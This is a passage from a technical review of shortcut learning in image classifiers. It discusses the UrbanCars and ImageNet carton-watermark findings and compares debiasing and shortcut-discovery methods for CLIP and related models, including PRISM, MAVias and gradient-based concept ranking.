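Methods that infer the shortcut from a network's early errors also have difficulty because the network learns the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, its predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, they matched each in roughly 71%. The results of Just Train Twice therefore depended on when the first network stopped training. Stopping after one pass reduced the drop in accuracy from an unusual background to 8.1 points but raised the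 drop from an unusual object to 13.3. Stopping after two passes led to drops of 23.3 points for the background and 5.3 for the object.

Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, fits a separate last layer for each kind of edited image, such as cars with swapped backgrounds or cars with swapped objects. Another classifier estimates which kind of edit a new image resembles and weights the last layers accordingly. The losses shrank to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method needs no shortcut labels for individual images, but the user has to know which shortcuts exist and be able to edit them in images.

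### The watermark on the cartons

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many training pictures in the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person, but none of the validation pictures do. A ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of images overall.

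They then put a transparent watermark on every validation image. The ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Averaged across all the models they tested, accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7 points and overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points. Their watermark was the Chinese word for "shortcut", so its content didn't have to match the training images.

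The link to cartons explains only part of the fall in overall accuracy. The ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by 7.6 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 26.7 points. The watermark must also have hidden parts of the objects or interfered with recognition in other ways. The rise in accuracy on cartons is better evidence of a shortcut, because covering part of a carton shouldn't make it easier to recognise.

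Larger models depended on the watermark less. CLIP, for example, gained 12 points on cartons. LAION, a collection used to train some versions of CLIP, also contains cartons with watermarks, so this bias could come from pretraining.

Retraining the last layer of a frozen ResNet-50 on repainted images made it depend less on texture, but increased the accuracy it gained on carton images from a watermark from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the increase amounts to three images. Many of the increases that Li and colleagues count as Whac-A-Mole effects on ImageNet are even smaller, and some amount to a single image. The UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence of the effect.

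SWAG, a vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, showed a larger trade-off. With only a new last layer fitted to ImageNet, it lost 19.8 points on drawings and other renditions, while a transformer trained on ImageNet alone lost 50.4. But SWAG lost 10.4 points from mismatched backgrounds, compared with 5.4 for the ImageNet-only transformer.

### Removing biases by name

Because CLIP was trained on captions, it might be possible to remove a bias without labelling images by describing the bias in words, finding the corresponding direction in CLIP's features, and removing that direction. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods on UrbanCars, keeping CLIP frozen.

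One of them, PRISM, gives a language model the names of the classes and asks what might bias a classifier. The language model then describes scenes in which the class and the suspected bias vary independently. From these descriptions, PRISM learns a projection that makes scenes differing only in the bias look the same, and applies it to the image features. A simpler version, PRISM-mini, removes the bias directions without any training. For a single direction *u* of length 1, this changes the features *z* to

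*z* − (*z* · *u*)*u*

Mertia and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the features before and after each correction. They also replaced the language model's suggestions with descriptions of the true shortcuts. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in which both shortcuts mislead.

| Features | Source of the bias description | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 38.7% |
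| PRISM | Language model | 3.2% |
| PRISM | True shortcuts | 17.7% |
| PRISM-mini | Language model | 11.3% |
| PRISM-mini | True shortcuts | 21.0% |

Better descriptions helped, but even with correct ones, both methods performed well below the classifier with no debiasing. Mean accuracy on the balanced test set also fell, so the methods didn't trade average accuracy for robustness.

The proposed explanation is that the two biases overlap. Mertia and colleagues used text to derive a direction for each bias, removing what the directions share with the car classes. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.58 (0 means perpendicular, 1 means the same direction). Removing one direction therefore leaves √(1 − 0.58²), or 81%, of the other's length, and the classifier can shift to relying on what remains.

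Overlap alone doesn't explain the failure. If the directions were at right angles, removing one would leave all of the other, and a projection that removes both at once works at any angle. Overlap matters more if a method subtracts the directions one after the other, because the second subtraction can put back part of the first direction. Another likely problem is that the text directions contain information about the cars, or don't match how CLIP encodes backgrounds and objects in images. Losing information about the cars would also explain the lower mean accuracy.

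Some text-based methods did better. CLIP can classify an image without a fitted last layer by comparing it with a description of each class. With the original features, this approach misclassified every car in the worst group. Two other debiasing methods raised worst-group accuracy to 58.1% (FairerCLIP) and 61.3% (SEM_i). FairerCLIP requires the user to name the bias, but SEM_i doesn't. Both did better than the plain linear classifier's 38.7%, so the results are evidence against PRISM and similar methods, but not against every use of text.

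### Separating images that look too similar

Mertia and colleagues' own method works without a description of the bias. In CLIP's features, two pictures of the same type of car on the same type of background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the type of background lowered it to 0.589, and changing only the type of car lowered it to 0.584. The background therefore affects CLIP's features almost as much as the car does.

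When two cars of different types share a background, it matches one car's type and contradicts the other's. In UrbanCars, 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of pairs of different types share a background by chance, and 18.1% share a background, an object or both. Among the 986 most similar of the 16 million pairs, however, 94.8% shared at least one of these shortcuts, and 47.6% shared both. Similar images from different classes can therefore help find examples that contradict a shortcut. SelecMix also uses this idea to choose which images to blend.

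The method learns a matrix that transforms all the features. It selects very similar pairs from different classes and dissimilar pairs from the same class, then minimises

average of max(0, *s* − *m*₁) over the first set + average of max(0, *m*₂ − *s*) over the second

where *s* is the cosine similarity after the transformation. Training pushes pairs in the first set apart until their similarity falls to *m*₁ and pulls pairs in the second set together until theirs reaches *m*₂. A linear classifier is then fitted to the new features.

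Worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs, rose to 81.2% with either a linear classifier or text comparisons. Mean accuracy on the balanced test set was 90.6% with the linear classifier and 89.8% with text comparisons. In the main results, the original linear classifier has a mean accuracy of 81.2%, but in the supplement it has 83.9%. Only 83.9% is possible if the test set has eight groups of 62 images, as the other scores imply. The linear classifier's gain in mean accuracy is therefore probably about seven points, not nine.

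In a group of 62 images, one car changes accuracy by 1.6 points, so the 42-point gain in the worst group is far too large to be noise. The gain is also good evidence that frozen CLIP features contain usable information about the cars. Apart from rescaling each image's features, multiplying them by a matrix and then applying a linear classifier is equivalent to using a different last layer, so the original last layer was weighting that information badly.

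The choice of encoder matters almost as much as the debiasing. The table gives worst-group accuracy for single runs with a linear classifier.

| Frozen encoder | Original features | Transformed features |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38.7% | 83.9% |
| SigLIP | 62.9% | 87.1% |
| DINOv3 | 80.6% | 83.9% |

DINOv3, which learned from images without text, did nearly as well before debiasing as CLIP did after it. Debiasing improved DINOv3's score by about three points, a difference of two cars.

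The method needs examples that contradict the shortcut, so its advantage should shrink when they are scarce. Mertia and colleagues tested this on the task of judging age from face photographs. The table compares the method's worst-group accuracy with that of a linear classifier.

| Contradicting examples in training | Original CLIP | PRISM | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78.0% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
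| 1% | 82.8% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| 2% | 87.6% | 89.6% | 90.7% |
| 5% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 95.9% |

At 0.5%, the lead over PRISM was less than one point. At that level with text comparisons, the new method scored 88.0%, slightly behind SEM_i's 88.4%. If no examples contradicted the shortcut, similar faces from different classes couldn't share it, and the method would push them apart for some other reason.

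The method also involves choosing similarity thresholds on a validation set. The UrbanCars validation images are group-balanced, so accuracy on them gives some information about the shortcuts even without shortcut labels.

### Searching for unnamed shortcuts

An image's contents can suggest possible shortcuts that a language model wouldn't list from class names alone. *MAVias* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) starts with training images and class labels. A tagging model lists what is visible in each image, using a vocabulary of 4,585 words. GPT-4o then selects the tags unrelated to the class as possible biases. For a picture of a sedan, these might include "forest" and "hydrant".

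A second model turns the irrelevant tags into a list of numbers, from which a small extra layer produces a score for each class. During training, these scores are added to those of the main network:

combined score = score from the image + score from the irrelevant tags

If the tags alone clearly point to the correct label, little error remains, so the image hardly influences the main network. Images whose tags point to the wrong label influence it much more. An extra term in the loss prevents either part from dominating. After training, Sarridis and colleagues discard the tag scores, leaving a debiased classifier and a list of suspected shortcuts.

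On UrbanCars, accuracy fell by 4.1 points when the background was unusual, 2.4 when the co-occurring object was, and 6.7 when both were. The smallest drops among other methods without shortcut labels were 8.1, 10.5 and 40.1 points, though not all from the same method. The tags for country cars included "cow", so a language model given information about the image can help identify the second shortcut.

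The method misses anything that the tags don't describe. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 93.7% with the full vocabulary to 91.1% with 30% of it and 79.4% with 20%. No ordinary vocabulary covers traces of JPEG compression or a particular camera. GPT-4o also misjudges some tags. On UrbanCars, about one in ten tags that it accepted as relevant to the classes was a possible shortcut (89.2% precision), and it treated more than a quarter of the truly relevant tags as biases (71.7% recall).

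One of Sarridis and colleagues' evaluations also defines its groups using tags that MAVias found. That evaluation can show whether MAVias reduces the biases it detects, but not which biases it misses. Their tests with the known shortcuts in UrbanCars and Waterbirds don't have this problem.

#### Using gradients to rank concepts

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) searches the network's own features, so it doesn't need a vocabulary. The method requires a frozen classifier and held-out images with class labels. It cuts the images assigned to each class into patches and breaks the patches' features into about ten recurring patterns, called concepts. One concept might respond to feathers and another to waves.

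For every misclassified image, the method calculates how its features *a* would have to change to reduce the error:

*a*′ = *a* − *d* × gradient of the loss with respect to *a*

The network's weights stay fixed, and *d* sets the size of the change. Suppose a waterbird on land would be classified correctly if the "waves" concept were added, and a landbird on water would be classified correctly if it were removed. The concept then gets a high bias score:

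score = ½ × (net share of missed waterbirds where the change adds it + net share of false waterbirds where the change removes it)

The output is a ranked list of concepts, each with example patches and a direction that can be subtracted from the features. On Waterbirds, subtracting the highest-scoring concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while subtracting the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. On CelebA, subtracting the highest-scoring concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%, while random subtraction gave 45.4%. The random result on CelebA has a reported uncertainty of 17.9 points, so the advantage over random subtraction is much less certain there.

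The classifier has to make enough errors for the scores to be reliable, and the method relies on those errors coming from missing or misleading shortcuts. If a bird is hidden behind a branch, the change that corrects the error could add a genuine bird feature, which would look like a bias. The patches are also poorly suited to shortcuts spread across an image. On CelebA, the method found hair shape and length instead of gender as a whole, and none of its concepts correlated strongly with gender.

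#### Mapping groups of shortcuts

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) looks for different places where the same attribute influences a classifier. The user has to name the attribute first. The method also needs two reference networks trained on approximately balanced data, one to predict the class and one to predict the attribute.

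Each network produces a heatmap of the regions that influence its prediction. Achara and colleagues divide the heatmaps into a grid, rank the regions, and subtract from the other two maps what the balanced classifier can explain. If the remaining patterns agree, the original classifier probably relies on regions associated with the attribute. A similar comparison finds regions associated with the task. Clustering the results gives maps of recurring patterns, along with example images and error rates.

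People can use these maps to find images that need checking. In one CelebA group, nine of the ten most typical images were misclassified, nine showed men, and eight showed people with blond hair. The maps can also guide changes to the features. On Waterbirds, weakening shortcut regions and strengthening task regions in a vision transformer reduced the 41.6-point gap between its best and worst groups by 9.7 points and raised mean accuracy by 3.7 points.

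The method can't find an attribute that nobody suspects, and it examines only one attribute at a time. It is also less useful for shortcuts without a clear location, such as the colours produced by a hospital's scanner. The balanced reference classifier is already less biased than the corrected network, with a much smaller gap on Waterbirds (about 6 points), so the maps are more useful for investigating an existing model than for replacing it.

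### When a plausible explanation isn't enough

A heatmap or a list of suspected shortcuts can look convincing but fail to predict how a model will behave. When Achara and colleagues covered the regions that their maps associated with the Waterbirds background, the gap between groups widened by 0.9 to 7.4 points. This shows that a map of the background doesn't reliably predict what removing the background will do. The maps could still be right, because covering parts of an image creates unfamiliar pictures.

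Alavi's November 2026 experiments use a method that describes suspected shortcuts in words and then tests them. It compares images that a network misclassifies or finds difficult with those it classifies confidently. A vision language model captions both sets, and a language model turns the differences into a list of suspected shortcuts. The method then edits each suspected shortcut and measures how much the network's scores change. It identified the background as a shortcut on Waterbirds, both shortcuts on UrbanCars, and gender on CelebA.

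The first version of the test was too easy to pass. It compared each edit with minor image changes that should be irrelevant. All the initial explanations passed, but so did 10 of 30 placebos, such as exchanging one land background for another. The test also reported reliance on shortcuts in 9 of 28 cases where Alavi had already removed them. Large edits change a network's scores even when the shortcut's value stays the same. When Alavi compared each edit with a placebo of the same kind, both counts fell to zero, and all the initial explanations still passed.

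A correct explanation also doesn't guarantee a successful repair. On Waterbirds, retraining gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.5% when the method could choose from exact, ready-made edits, but 80.0% when an image generator made the edits. On the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. On CelebA, the method correctly identified gender as the shortcut, but the check on the edits rejected the direct change of gender, and worst-group accuracy was 42.8%, slightly below the 44.8% from standard training.

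That check matters because an edit can accidentally change the core feature while the image keeps its old label. In Alavi's linear model, suppose the core feature is right 99% of the time, the classes are balanced, and a shortcut with 95% reliability remains. The method then tolerates such errors in at most

(0.99 − 0.95) / (2 × 0.99 − 1) ≈ 4%

of the edited images before the shortcut outweighs the core feature. If no shortcut remains, the limit is 50%. Real networks can be less tolerant, partly because unequal classes lower the limit. On Waterbirds with randomised backgrounds and the watermark left in place, 5% of bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

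### How real biases differ from benchmark biases

Benchmarks usually contain one or two strong shortcuts that affect every image. Kuang and colleagues found that only 8% of COCO images have a notably predictive feature, which suggests that such widespread shortcuts are unusual. The carton watermark is also narrow, concentrated in one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Sarridis and colleagues note that ImageNet's biases vary widely between classes and are often too weak to train a deliberately biased network. Methods that use such a network's errors may therefore gain little useful information from them.

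Researchers sometimes strengthen a bias because the original effect is too small to study. Achara and colleagues first trained on a version of Waterbirds with 500 contradicting samples and found minimal differences between groups, so they reduced the contradicting images to 200 out of 10,000. A stronger bias makes repairs easier to compare, but it shows little about how often a model needs one. Mertia and colleagues tested one departure from the usual design, making one type of car up to nine times as common as the other. Worst-group accuracy stayed near 81% with the linear classifier, though both shortcuts were as strong as before.

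Several weak shortcuts could together outweigh a core cue. In the log-odds example, a cue that is right 60% of the time has a weight of only 0.41, but six independent ones have a combined weight of 2.43, more than the 2.20 of a core cue that is right 90% of the time. All six would be wrong at once in only 0.4% of images like those in the training set, so ordinary accuracy would hardly reveal the problem. However, a new camera or hospital could change several of them at once. Balancing the data across every combination of the six cues and two classes would require 128 groups.

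Tests that change one shortcut at a time can miss shortcuts when a model relies on several. In an experiment with eight planted shortcuts, Alavi found that changing one rarely altered a prediction because the other seven still favored the original answer. A test that counted altered predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, whereas measuring changes in the model's scores revealed all eight.

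The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes a related objection to the usual evaluations, which check whether a model avoids known shortcuts. A model can pass them by using unknown shortcuts instead of the core feature. In Alavi's experiment, randomising four of the eight shortcuts lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where the only misleading shortcuts were among the other four.
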